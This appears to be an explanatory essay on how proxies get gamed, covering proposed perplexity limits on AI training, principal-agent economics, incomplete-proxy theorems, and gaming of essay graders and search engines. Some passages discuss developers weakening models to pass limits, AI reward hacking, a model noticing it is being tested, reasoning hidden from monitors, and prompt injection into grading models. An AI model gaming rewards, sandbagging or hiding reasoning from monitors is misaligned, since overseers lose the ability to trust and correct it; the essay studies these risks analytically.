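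Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 12. If one splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other into 15, they score 1.2 and 0.8 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve that problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside organisation could assemble a shared text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

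### Making the score worse on purpose

Most people who game a proxy want a better score, but under a perplexity limit, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable.

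An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down in its final phase and adding a second training objective. Either could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. A company might also make these changes for honest reasons, so an auditor could struggle to say what counts as gaming.

Kaplan's argument about cost is the strongest part of the reply. Nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making that number worse. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. A company therefore has more to lose by faking a low score on the capability index, even though the index has a less elegant definition. This protection is commercial, so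 it is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. The company could submit a deliberately weakened copy for testing and keep the full version for its own researchers.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores. Four recent Claude models went through the same later training, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated alignment tests. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to realise that Anthropic was testing it. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

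Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a first step, provided a third party enforces it and developers amend the standard when someone finds a way round it. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would test unreleased models. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so both sides would use a proxy with more signals.

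## Does each added signal make a proxy harder to game?

Adding a signal can make a proxy easier to game. Suppose a search engine scores pages by the average of two signals, and a site owner can buy a point of either signal for $10. Raising the average by one point costs $20. The engineers then add a third signal, which site owners learn to fake for $1 a point. A site owner can now raise the average by one point by buying three points of the new signal for $3. If the engine had instead scored each page by its lowest signal, the owner of a page with equal signals would have had to buy a point of each, and the third signal would have raised the price of a one-point gain from $20 to $21.

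An added signal can make a proxy harder or easier to game, depending on how difficult the signal is to fake, how the engineers combine it with the others, and which qualities the proxy still leaves out. Economists have studied these questions in the context of pay since the 1970s, because a bonus formula is a proxy for the work an employer wants.

### Why even a poor signal can be worth using

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The employer can pay for output, but output depends partly on luck, and workers want compensation for uncertain pay. Holmström proved that adding a second signal to the contract can make both sides better off if, and only if, the signal carries information about effort that output does not already carry. This is the *informativeness principle*. A signal y adds nothing to output x when the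 probability of seeing both, given effort a, splits into two factors:

f(x, y, given a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Because effort, a, appears only in the second factor and y only in the first, y gives no further evidence about a once the employer knows x. In car insurance, for example, if careful driving makes accidents rarer but no less severe, the size of the damage gives no further evidence of the driver's care once the insurer knows there was an accident. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge the driver a fixed sum for any accident and cover the rest.

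In this example with invented numbers, a worker's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, minus 40 if they work hard, and another job would give them a satisfaction of 160. Hard work produces good output 80% of the time, and slacking does so 40% of the time. An employer who could see effort would pay a flat $40,000, because √40,000 − 40 = 160. An employer who sees only output has to pay $48,400 for good output and $14,400 for poor output. That averages $41,600, and the extra $1,600 compensates the worker for the risk.

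The employer could also add an inspector who is barely better than a coin toss, giving a good report 55% of the time when the worker tries hard and 50% of the time otherwise. The best contract that uses these reports lowers the cost of risk to about $1,568. An inspector who gives a good report 80% of the time when the worker tries hard and 50% otherwise would lower it to about $753. The less accurate inspector still helps because the employer can give the reports a small effect on pay.

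The principle applies only if the signal is free, and Holmström noted that an informative signal may not help if the employer has already chosen a simple form of contract, such as a fixed rate per item. The original proof also considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a different condition that covers large ones. More importantly for gaming, the worker in this model chooses only how hard to work, so they can't bribe the inspector or neglect another part of the job.

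### Why rewarding a good measure can backfire

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, which is puzzling if every informative signal belongs in the contract. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model of workers who have several tasks. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a simple version. A salesperson affects both the number of sales, which the firm can count exactly, and the firm's reputation, for which it has only patchy customer feedback. Time spent on one task makes the other more burdensome, so a high commission on sales draws effort away from reputation.

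The firm can protect its reputation by paying for good feedback or by lowering the sales commission. If the tasks compete fully for the salesperson's time and the firm can't do without either, it has to reward both equally. Strong rewards for noisy feedback would make pay too risky, so both rewards must be fairly weak. If the firm has no measure of reputation, the best commission is zero, even though it can count sales perfectly. The salesperson may still do some work without a commission, because people don't dislike all work.

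Holmström also treats faking as a second task. Managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools on a 2009 test that counted towards teachers' and schools' results. Neither case shows that the measure was uninformative before people were pressured to raise it.

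The informativeness principle and the multitask model are compatible because having a signal is different from rewarding it strongly. An employer who can commit to ignoring a free signal is no worse off for having it, since they can still use the old contract. The multitask model shows that the best weight may be small or zero, even for an accurate measure. Engineers who weight a new signal by how well it predicted quality before anyone tried to game it can easily give it too much weight.

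### What happens to the qualities left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimizer raises an incomplete proxy as far as possible. In its model, people value several features of the world, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising indefinitely. The proxy increases with each feature it includes and does not depend on the others. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum.

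The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer has finished but an unmentioned feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources that the optimizer could use to raise a mentioned feature. This would increase the proxy, so the optimizer can't have finished.

Their example is a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. They tried all six pairs of features as the proxy. In every case, total value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

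The theorem assumes that every unmeasured feature uses resources that could go to a measured one. This is often true, since time spent checking facts can't be spent getting links. The assumption fails if a measured feature depends on an unmeasured one, for example if readers stay longer on accurate pages and the site has no easier way to keep them.

A feature reaching its minimum isn't always disastrous, so a further condition is needed to show that optimizing the proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used *compactness*, which requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimums are ignored. Roughly, lowering one feature forever to raise another must eventually reduce total value. They proved that under this condition the final state can be arbitrarily bad, provided that a feature the proxy leaves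 out can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the feature the proxy omits may not be able to fall far. Suppose value is x + y, feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Compactness holds, but an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) and measures only x ends at about (4.25, 0), which raises value from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, although a proxy can obviously do harm even when value has a lower limit.

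Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best affordable state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually does worse than leaving things alone.

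A third feature shows what adding signals does. Let value be x + y + z, with 2^x + 2^y + 2^z at most 20, no feature below 0, and a start of 2.5 each. The start is worth 7.5 and leaves some resources unused. Suppose the optimizer uses up the spare resources first and only then takes from the unmeasured features:

| Features measured | Highest value on the way | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.12 | 4.17 |
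| Two | 8.18 | 6.50 |
| Three | 8.21 | 8.21 |

With two features measured, for example, z ends at 0 and uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20. The two measured features share the remaining 19, so each reaches log₂(9.5), or about 3.25. Two signals are much better than one, but they still leave the world worse than if nobody had optimized anything. The second signal hardly raises the peak, and nearly all of its benefit comes from limiting the damage afterward.

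Both of Neth's conditions hold here. The best state has all three features at about 2.74, and no state with z at 0 is worth more than 6.50. Whether measuring two features helps depends on their starting values, though. If each feature had begun at 2, for a total of 6, measuring two would have produced a small gain, but measuring one would still have done harm. Incomplete proxies are therefore most dangerous when the qualities they leave out are already high.

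### Taking effort from the omitted quality

An optimizer that partly cares about the target won't drive the omitted qualities all the way down. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems of this kind. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. The designers value quality i at w, and the reward gives weight r to each quality it covers. The *alignment gap*, λ, is the degree to which the system follows the reward and not the designers' own values. The system then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

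covered quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

omitted quality: (1 − λ)w

Take three qualities that the designers value equally, with w = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.5 and a total effort of 1. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. A covered quality has a weight of 1 and an omitted one has a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so a covered quality gets four times as much effort as an omitted one:

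| Qualities covered | Effort on each covered quality | Effort on each omitted quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.333 | 1.732 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.633 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | – | 1.732 |

Covering a second quality raises the total from 1.633 to 1.667, but it cuts the effort left for the quality that is still omitted by a third. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether designers can accept less of one quality in exchange for more of another. If the omitted quality were the safety of medical advice, and the advice became dangerous once effort on safety fell below 0.15, adding the second signal would do harm despite the higher total.

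The first row shows a weakness in the model. With no evaluation, the formulas give the best possible result, because in the model the system always spends its whole budget and has only the designers' values to follow. In practice, designers use rewards partly to get a system to do the task at all. The model leaves out that benefit, so designers can't use it to decide whether to evaluate.

Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, and they conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". Their central result does follow when the reward leaves some qualities out, but it is less clear that a reward must always do so. They argue that even a holistic judge, which grades a whole piece of work, covers only one dimension if it gives a single score. But a teacher who gives an essay one mark can still take spelling,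 evidence and argument into account, and a pupil who knows this has a reason to work on all three. The reward in their own model is also a single sum. A single score can therefore cover several qualities, provided each of them raises it.

They also calculate a *distortion index*, an action weight divided by the designers' weight, to predict which qualities will get too much effort. They state that a covered quality gets too little effort when its index is below 1, but this is wrong in the example above. If the reward covers one quality with r = 0.9, that quality's index is 0.95, yet it gets 64% of the effort instead of a third. Effort depends on a quality's weight relative to the others, so an index of 0.95 is high when the other indices are 0.5.

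Wang and Huang's most alarming claim is that hacking becomes more severe "without bound" as AI agents gain tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, since one tool's output may be the wrong input for another. If a fifth of pairs matter, ten tools create 19 qualities to check and 100 tools create 1,090. Evaluators who add two checks per tool could cover all 19 qualities but only 18% of the 1,090.

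The fall in coverage is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from their effort model. With the weights used above, and a share k of the qualities covered, total value as a fraction of the best possible is:

(1 + k) / √(1 + 3k)

This is lowest, at 94%, when a third of the qualities are covered. It is 95% at 18% coverage and rises towards 100% as coverage approaches zero. The loss would be larger if the few covered qualities were rewarded much more heavily, or if the omitted qualities mattered more than the covered ones. The second possibility is a good reason to choose which qualities to cover by importance rather than ease of checking.

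### Sums, products and gates

The rule for combining signals affects whether a site owner can neglect some of them. If the proxy adds its signals, a page with signals of 9, 1 and 1 scores 11 and a page with 3, 3 and 3 scores 9, so one high signal can make up for two low ones. If the proxy multiplies them, the first page scores 9 and the second scores 27. A low signal then holds back the whole score, and raising it from 1 to 2 helps as much as raising another from 9 to 18.

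One of Marinos's readers suggested multiplying signals for this reason. Multiplying makes lopsided gaming less rewarding, but it has drawbacks. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so an excellent new page that nobody has linked to yet would score nothing. A gamer also knows to spend money on whichever signal is lowest, and if that signal is cheap to fake, multiplying offers little protection.

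Neither rule accounts for a quality that no signal measures. Two pages with signals of 3, 3 and 3 get the same score even if one is accurate and the other is invented. In the three-feature case above, the optimizer would still end with x and y at 3.25 and z at 0 if x × y replaced x + y.

When a proxy is a weighted sum, adding a signal with a poorly chosen weight can make the outcome far worse, even if the signal is a genuine part of the target. Suppose the true value is 10x + y + z, with the same limits as before. An optimizer that measures only x reaches a true value of about 42. If the engineers add y to the proxy but give it ten times the weight of x, the optimizer puts most of its resources into y, and the true value falls to about 12.

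A *gate* requires each signal to pass a threshold and ignores any excess, so a huge score on one signal can't make up for failure on another. But thresholds create new ways to game the measure. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, someone who has already reached the target, or can't reach it, gains by pushing sales into the next month. A fixed commission on every sale removes that incentive because the next sale is always worth the same. Gates therefore suit qualities where exceeding the threshold adds no value, such as a page being free of malware.

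The rule also matters when signals go wrong by accident. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as the proxy score rises. As with Goodhart's curse, bell-shaped errors need not be disastrous. But in one of their examples, where extreme errors are more likely and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero. They suggest combining several proxies as future work.

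Averaging several signals gives limited protection against rare, enormous errors, because one such error can still carry a page to the top. A median is more resistant. If each of three signals has an independent 1% chance of being wildly too high, at least one will be wrong for about 3% of pages, but the median will be wildly wrong for only about 0.03%, because at least two signals must fail together. This advantage disappears if the same trick raises all three. AI developers face similar choices when they combine rewards in training.

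### How much weight a fakeable signal deserves

In Holmström's model of faking, the employer values only real work, but the measure counts real and fake work equally. If faking a unit takes the worker as much effort as producing a real one, the best reward for each measured unit is half of what a real unit is worth. If faking takes four times as much effort, the best reward rises to four-fifths. A weaker reward leads to less real work but also less effort wasted on faking.

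Economists have found a similar result for scores that are meant to predict quality. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, in work published in 2022, showed that someone who makes decisions using manipulable data should commit to using it less than the data seem to justify. A simplified version shows why. Suppose each page has a quality q, and its owner has a knack for gaming, g. The two are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Owners game harder when the signal counts for more, so if the search engine gives the signal a weight w:

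signal = q + w × g

estimate of quality = w × signal

average squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part of the error comes from using too little of the real information, and the second comes from gaming. A weight of 1 gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the signal. If engineers keep refitting the weight to the latest data as owners respond, they settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.318. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.289.

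To keep the weight at 0.59, the engineers have to resist the temptation to refit it. Owners game less at that weight, so the data look cleaner, and an ordinary statistical fit would give a weight of 0.74. If the engineers adopt that weight, owners will game more and the data will get worse again.

The same example shows when a second signal helps:

| Second signal | Best weights | Average squared error |
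|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| The same trick raises both signals | 0.59 in total | 0.289 |
| Each signal needs its own trick, at its own cost | 0.39 each | 0.141 |
| Nobody can fake the second signal, but it has random noise with a variance of 1 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.188 |

A second signal doesn't help here if the same trick games both. If gaming it takes a separate trick, adding it halves the error, even though owners who are good at one trick are equally good at the other. Splitting the weight between the two signals makes each trick less rewarding, so owners do less of both. A noisy signal that nobody can fake also helps a lot. For example, a search engine could pay a random sample of people to check pages, and their verdicts would be useful even if they often disagreed.

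In the last row, an ordinary statistical fit would give the fakeable signal a weight of 0.67 and the other 0.17. The best score shifts weight from the fakeable signal to the other one. Ian Ball found the same pattern in a more general model of scores with several features. He also found that publishing one combined score can be better than revealing every feature, because a decision-maker who sees them all will be tempted to rely too heavily on the manipulable ones.

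These models assume that the people who set the weights know how hard each signal is to fake. Engineers often learn this only after someone has faked the signal, so they may have to give a new signal a low weight at first and watch for faking.

### Does harder gaming pay better?

Marinos predicted that a richer proxy would drive out amateurs and make gaming more lucrative for the professionals who stayed. This can happen. Suppose gamed pages earn $1 million a year, which the gamers share equally, and gaming costs each of them $5,000. People join until there are 200 gamers, who each earn $5,000 and make no profit. Extra signals then raise the cost to $50,000 for amateurs and $20,000 for ten professional groups. Amateurs leave until 20 gamers remain, each earning $50,000. The ten groups then make a profit of $30,000 each.

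They make that profit only while other people can't copy their methods. If anyone could hire the same expertise for $20,000, there would be 50 gamers and nobody would profit. The prediction also assumes that gamed pages keep earning $1 million, but a better proxy should give some of the top results to honest sites. If gamed pages earned only $200,000 in total, the ten groups would earn $20,000 each and break even.

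Each gamer's profit is also a poor measure of how well searchers are served. In Marinos's scenario, the number of gamers falls from 200 to 20, but their pages still earn $1 million in total, so they presumably attract about as many visits. If so, searchers are no better off, and each remaining professional has more money to spend on finding new tricks. The added signals have helped if total visits to gamed pages fall, even if each remaining gamer earns more than before.

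### Diversification, secrecy and randomness

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends using several measures when no single one matches the goal, even if some of them are crude. A school judged only on reading and arithmetic has a reason to cut art classes, and counting the hours spent on art would reduce that pressure. But adding measures may achieve little if they share a weakness. Testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on every test, and it takes up more class time. Designers also have to protect each new measure from gaming, and people may stop responding if the added measures make the formula too hard to follow.

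Another option is to keep the measure secret. This works best when people understand the goal, as pupils do when they know the syllabus but not the exam questions. A secret tends to leak or become guessable with repeated use, so Manheim suggests using a measure once and then replacing it. A search engine can't easily do that, because it publishes its rankings all the time. Someone who owns many similar pages could change one feature on each and see which pages rise.

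Designers can also choose the measures or their weights after people have acted. Nobody can then aim at the exact formula, and the designers can drop a signal that people have obviously gamed. But the designers might choose a formula that favours their friends or confirms what they already believed. Manheim suggests letting them only adjust a list announced in advance, or leaving the choice to an outsider.

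Randomness can achieve something similar with less room for favouritism. Suppose an inspector can check only one of two subjects at a school, and learning in each subject grows with the square root of the time spent on it. If the inspector announces the subject in advance, the school spends all its time on that one, and total learning is 1. If the inspector instead picks the subject by coin toss after the teaching is over, the school does best by splitting its time equally, and total learning is about 1.41, with no extra work for the inspector.

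Random inspection is compatible with the informativeness principle. The principle implies that an employer shouldn't add pure chance to a worker's pay, because that makes pay riskier without giving the worker any more reason to try. But the result of a random inspection depends on what the worker did. Holmström pointed out in 1979 that an employer can save money by deciding at random whether to collect a signal, and still get information about effort. The random choice has to determine what the employer checks, and pay has to depend on what the check finds.

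People may still resent the randomness. Two schools that teach equally well can get different results because of an inspector's random choice, and Manheim warns that both randomness and secrecy can make a system seem unfair. Apparent unfairness matters more for a public exam or a court than for a spam filter. Repeated inspections would even out the luck over time, but not for a school that closes after one bad result.

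## What happened when essay graders, search engines and social feeds added signals?

Testing companies, search engines and social media platforms have spent decades adding signals to scores that people were trying to game. A new signal usually stopped one trick, but people then found another, which often took more effort. The overall benefit to students, searchers and viewers is harder to judge, because writers and video makers were also changing their work for other reasons.

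### The first essay grader

In 1966 Ellis Page, who worked on computer grading at the University of Connecticut, drew a distinction much like the one between a target and a signal. He used the word *trin* for a quality a teacher cares about, such as apt word choice, and *prox* for something countable that approximates it. Computers then couldn't judge whether a word was apt, but they could count the words in an essay that weren't on a list of common ones.

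*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes a program that measured 30 proxies in 272 essays by American school students. At least four teachers had judged each essay. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with their judgements, the number of commas 0.34 and essay length 0.32. A weighted sum of all 30 proxies had a correlation of 0.71. When Page fitted the weights to 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others, the program agreed with the four teachers about as well as they agreed with one another.

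Thirty weak signals had made a good prediction, but the students didn't know that a computer would be counting their commas.

### Tricking e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to American graduate schools, built a similar program called e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The researchers told them in detail how e-rater worked and had trained readers score the same essays.

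The readers agreed with each other to within one point on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%, according to a summary in NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. (NCTE is an American association of English teachers that opposes machine scoring.) The writers found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Some essays with the top score of 6 repeated whole paragraphs, or reused phrases from the question and simply agreed with it. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored too low. The writers were all trying to fool e-rater, so the 65% isn't an estimate of its accuracy in a normal exam.

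ETS responded by adding a flag for repetition. Flagged essays now go straight to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), so a student can't make up for repeated paragraphs by using longer words.

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the Babel generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays included the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life" and got a 6. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that 16 of 38 such essays got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were at least 950 words long.

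ETS then trained a program to recognise Babel essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that the program separated Babel essays from genuine ones without error. It also flagged 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human raters had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

Perelman objected that ETS had solved a problem that doesn't arise in exams, because students can't run Babel in an exam room. They can still pad their essays and memorise rare words. ETS researchers had tested the effect of rare words by replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of scores didn't change. Perelman thought the test was too mild, since 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

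The 2016 version of e-rater also had new scoring signals for grammaticality, coherence and the use of sources. By Perelman's reading of the ETS data, it still gave most nonsense essays between 3 and 5 out of 6 without the flag. Scores fell on some tasks, but on one test of English as a foreign language almost all the essays still got a 5. Most of the protection against nonsense essays therefore came from the flag, which detects only one kind of nonsense.

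### Memorised templates

People can use a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic, as a trick in a real exam. One popular template starts "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". Templates for the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect university places and residency, circulate widely online.

Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe Pearson's response, a program that measures how much of an essay matches known templates or the wording of the question. On 106 test responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the others.

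After Pearson introduced the program, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. The team looked at recent responses and social media and found that test takers had switched to new templates. Each update of the program raised the detection rate, which then fell again as word spread. Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell whether each wave of templates was smaller than the last.

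Online coaches increasingly told people to write about the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and check their grammar. Someone who can do all that knows a fair amount of English, so the easiest way to game the test had come to require more of the skill the test is meant to measure.

Scores alone often can't show who is gaming. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools were teaching students to memorise long passages. Perelman points to another possible cause that would produce the same gap. E-rater misses more than half of all errors with "a" and "the", which Mandarin speakers often find difficult.

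### Graders that can read

A change in who writes the essays can also inflate scores, even if nobody is trying to game the grader. Zhong, Hao and colleagues had ten language models write 2,000 GRE essays for *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024). Human raters gave the essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o an average of 4.67, and e-rater gave them 5.32. For an early version of Meta's Llama, the averages were 1.82 and 4.04. ETS had fitted e-rater to essays by people, who seldom write flawless sentences when they have little to say.

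Language models used as graders also seem to resist some of the old tricks. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a grader that used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to mark short answers about workplace and study dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of an answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. The same change had raised scores from an older kind of neural grader by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Answers written for a question that tested a different skill averaged 1.69. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average slightly, to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one grader.

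Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had language models mark about 1,500 essays from national trial exams in Estonia. The models' marks were about as close to the human marks as the human raters' were to each other. The study also examined the risk of prompt injection, in which a student writes instructions to the grading model into an essay. This risk doesn't arise with measures such as comma counts, because they don't involve a model that can follow instructions.

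Models can also penalise things they should ignore. The two open models tested in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave essays lower marks for informal or non-native phrasing.

Current graders vary widely in accuracy. For *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 American school essays. They measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more. Two human raters typically reach 0.745 on these essays, and testing companies usually require 0.70. The best open-weight model reached 0.604. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that the older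 e-rater agreed with human raters on GRE essays better than GPT-4 did.

Rangel and Davalos also found that a formula using only word count, fitted to 100 human-marked essays, reached 0.688, higher than every open-weight model. Combining word count with the marks of the three best models raised the figure to 0.758, about as good as a second human rater.

It would be risky to use that formula in an exam, because length, the signal that most improved agreement on old essays, is also the easiest to fake. In one version, an essay of median length (345 words) that the models mark as a 3 gets a final score of 3. If the models' marks stayed the same, padding the essay to about 500 words would raise its final score to 4.

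It is also unclear whether human marks should depend so much on length. Good writers tend to write more in a timed exam, but raters may also reward length for its own sake. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which found a similar gap between models and people, favours the second explanation. If so, some of the models' disagreement with people is an improvement.

### From keywords to clicks

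Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words, so site owners repeated popular search terms. Some pornographic sites added hundreds of unrelated terms to attract people searching for something else. Counting links made this less effective, because a page also needed links from other sites to rank well.

Spammers then manufactured links. Some search engines tried to limit this by counting only links from different hosts, so spammers wrote programs that searched the web for guest books and "signed" them with links. When some engines began to use clicks, spammers built bots that typed queries and clicked chosen results. Rose (2004), in *Why Is Web Search So Hard... to Evaluate?*, a paper from Yahoo, reports that many search engineers were spending all their time fighting spam instead of improving results.

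Clicks can mislead even without bots. Someone who searches for "first woman in space" may see Valentina Tereshkova's name on the results page and click on nothing. Someone looking for a particular site may click on three wrong ones first. A search engine that counted clicks as successes would treat the first search as a failure and the three wrong clicks as successes. Rose also notes that people click on provocative results that have nothing to do with their query.

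Google used clicks to rank results anyway. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, described its ranking system in October 2023 at the US government's antitrust trial against the company. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* (Goodwin, 2023) summarises the testimony and the documents released with it. One of the system's "maybe over a hundred" signals is Navboost, which dates from 2005 or earlier and records which results people clicked on over the past 13 months.

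Google's slides describe clicks as a proxy. According to the slides, ranking by clicks alone would promote clickbait and push down official pages, but showing people what they want to click on is "CLOSE to our goal". The slides recommend predicting clicks, boosting the results people would click on, and then "patch[ing] up problems" with quality and relevance.

About 16,000 human raters help to find those problems. They score the results for sample queries, and Google uses their scores to test ranking changes and train some of its models. A site owner can send fake clicks far more easily than influence a rater, but ratings are scarce. One slide compares about a million ratings with 100 billion clicks. It gives the example of people who search for a vet by typing "dr" and a name. Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for these searches. A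 set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. Raters also misjudge technical queries and undervalue recent pages.

Clicks and ratings therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses, as in the theoretical case where a noisy signal that nobody can fake improves one that people can manipulate. The documents don't show how much spam each signal removed. Google had a reason to play down clicks in court, because the government argued that Google's huge store of user data gave it an unfair advantage over rivals.

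### Content farms and product reviews

By about 2010, companies known as content farms were publishing thousands of cheap articles a day on whatever people were searching for. These pages matched the query without misrepresenting their topic. In February 2011 Google introduced an update, later known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of low-quality sites and noticeably changed 11.8% of its results in the United States.

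Google had an unusually good check on this update in data from a browser extension it had recently released, which let people block sites from their own results. It hadn't used that data to design the update. In their announcement, *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts wrote that the update affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This is evidence of a real improvement, because the sites' owners had no reason yet to game the extension.

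Search engines had more trouble with product reviews. Many review sites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something, so they can profit from ranking highly whether or not anyone has tried the product. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used these affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. On average, higher-ranked pages were more optimised for search engines and showed signs of lower text quality.

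Google's updates reduced the spam, but mostly for a short time. Its results were still somewhat better at the end of the year than at the start. Google replied that product reviews are a narrow sample of what people search for.

Affiliate links are also a rough measure of spam, because good sites may add them too if advertising pays less than it used to. The study can't fully separate the effect of sites learning to rank higher from the effect of more reviewers depending on commissions.

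Some well-known publishers also let outside companies exploit their standing with Google by hosting the companies' coupons and product recommendations. In March 2024 Google announced policies against this practice, which it calls site reputation abuse, and against mass-produced pages. Publishers complained that the site reputation policy punished legitimate business, and the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. Knowing that a newspaper hired a partner to write its mattress reviews isn't enough to tell whether the reviews are good.

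### Text written for answer engines

Language models have since made it very cheap to produce pages. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of English-language articles through an AI detector and estimated that machines had written about half of the new ones. But it estimated that people had written 86% of the articles it found ranking in Google's results. Google may have been filtering out a lot of machine-written text, or such text may tend to appear on sites that would rank badly anyway. The detector could also have missed the best machine-written articles.

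Site owners now also want their pages to feature in the replies of AI answer engines, which cite only a few pages each time. In *GEO* (short for "generative engine optimization"), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) rewrote pages in nine ways and measured how prominently the engines' answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics or references made a page up to 40% more visible. Keyword stuffing, an old method of raising search rankings, helped little or not at all.

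This could make the web better or worse. An honest author who adds a relevant statistic improves the page, but a spammer can invent one. An engine that favours pages with statistics will reward both unless it also checks the numbers.

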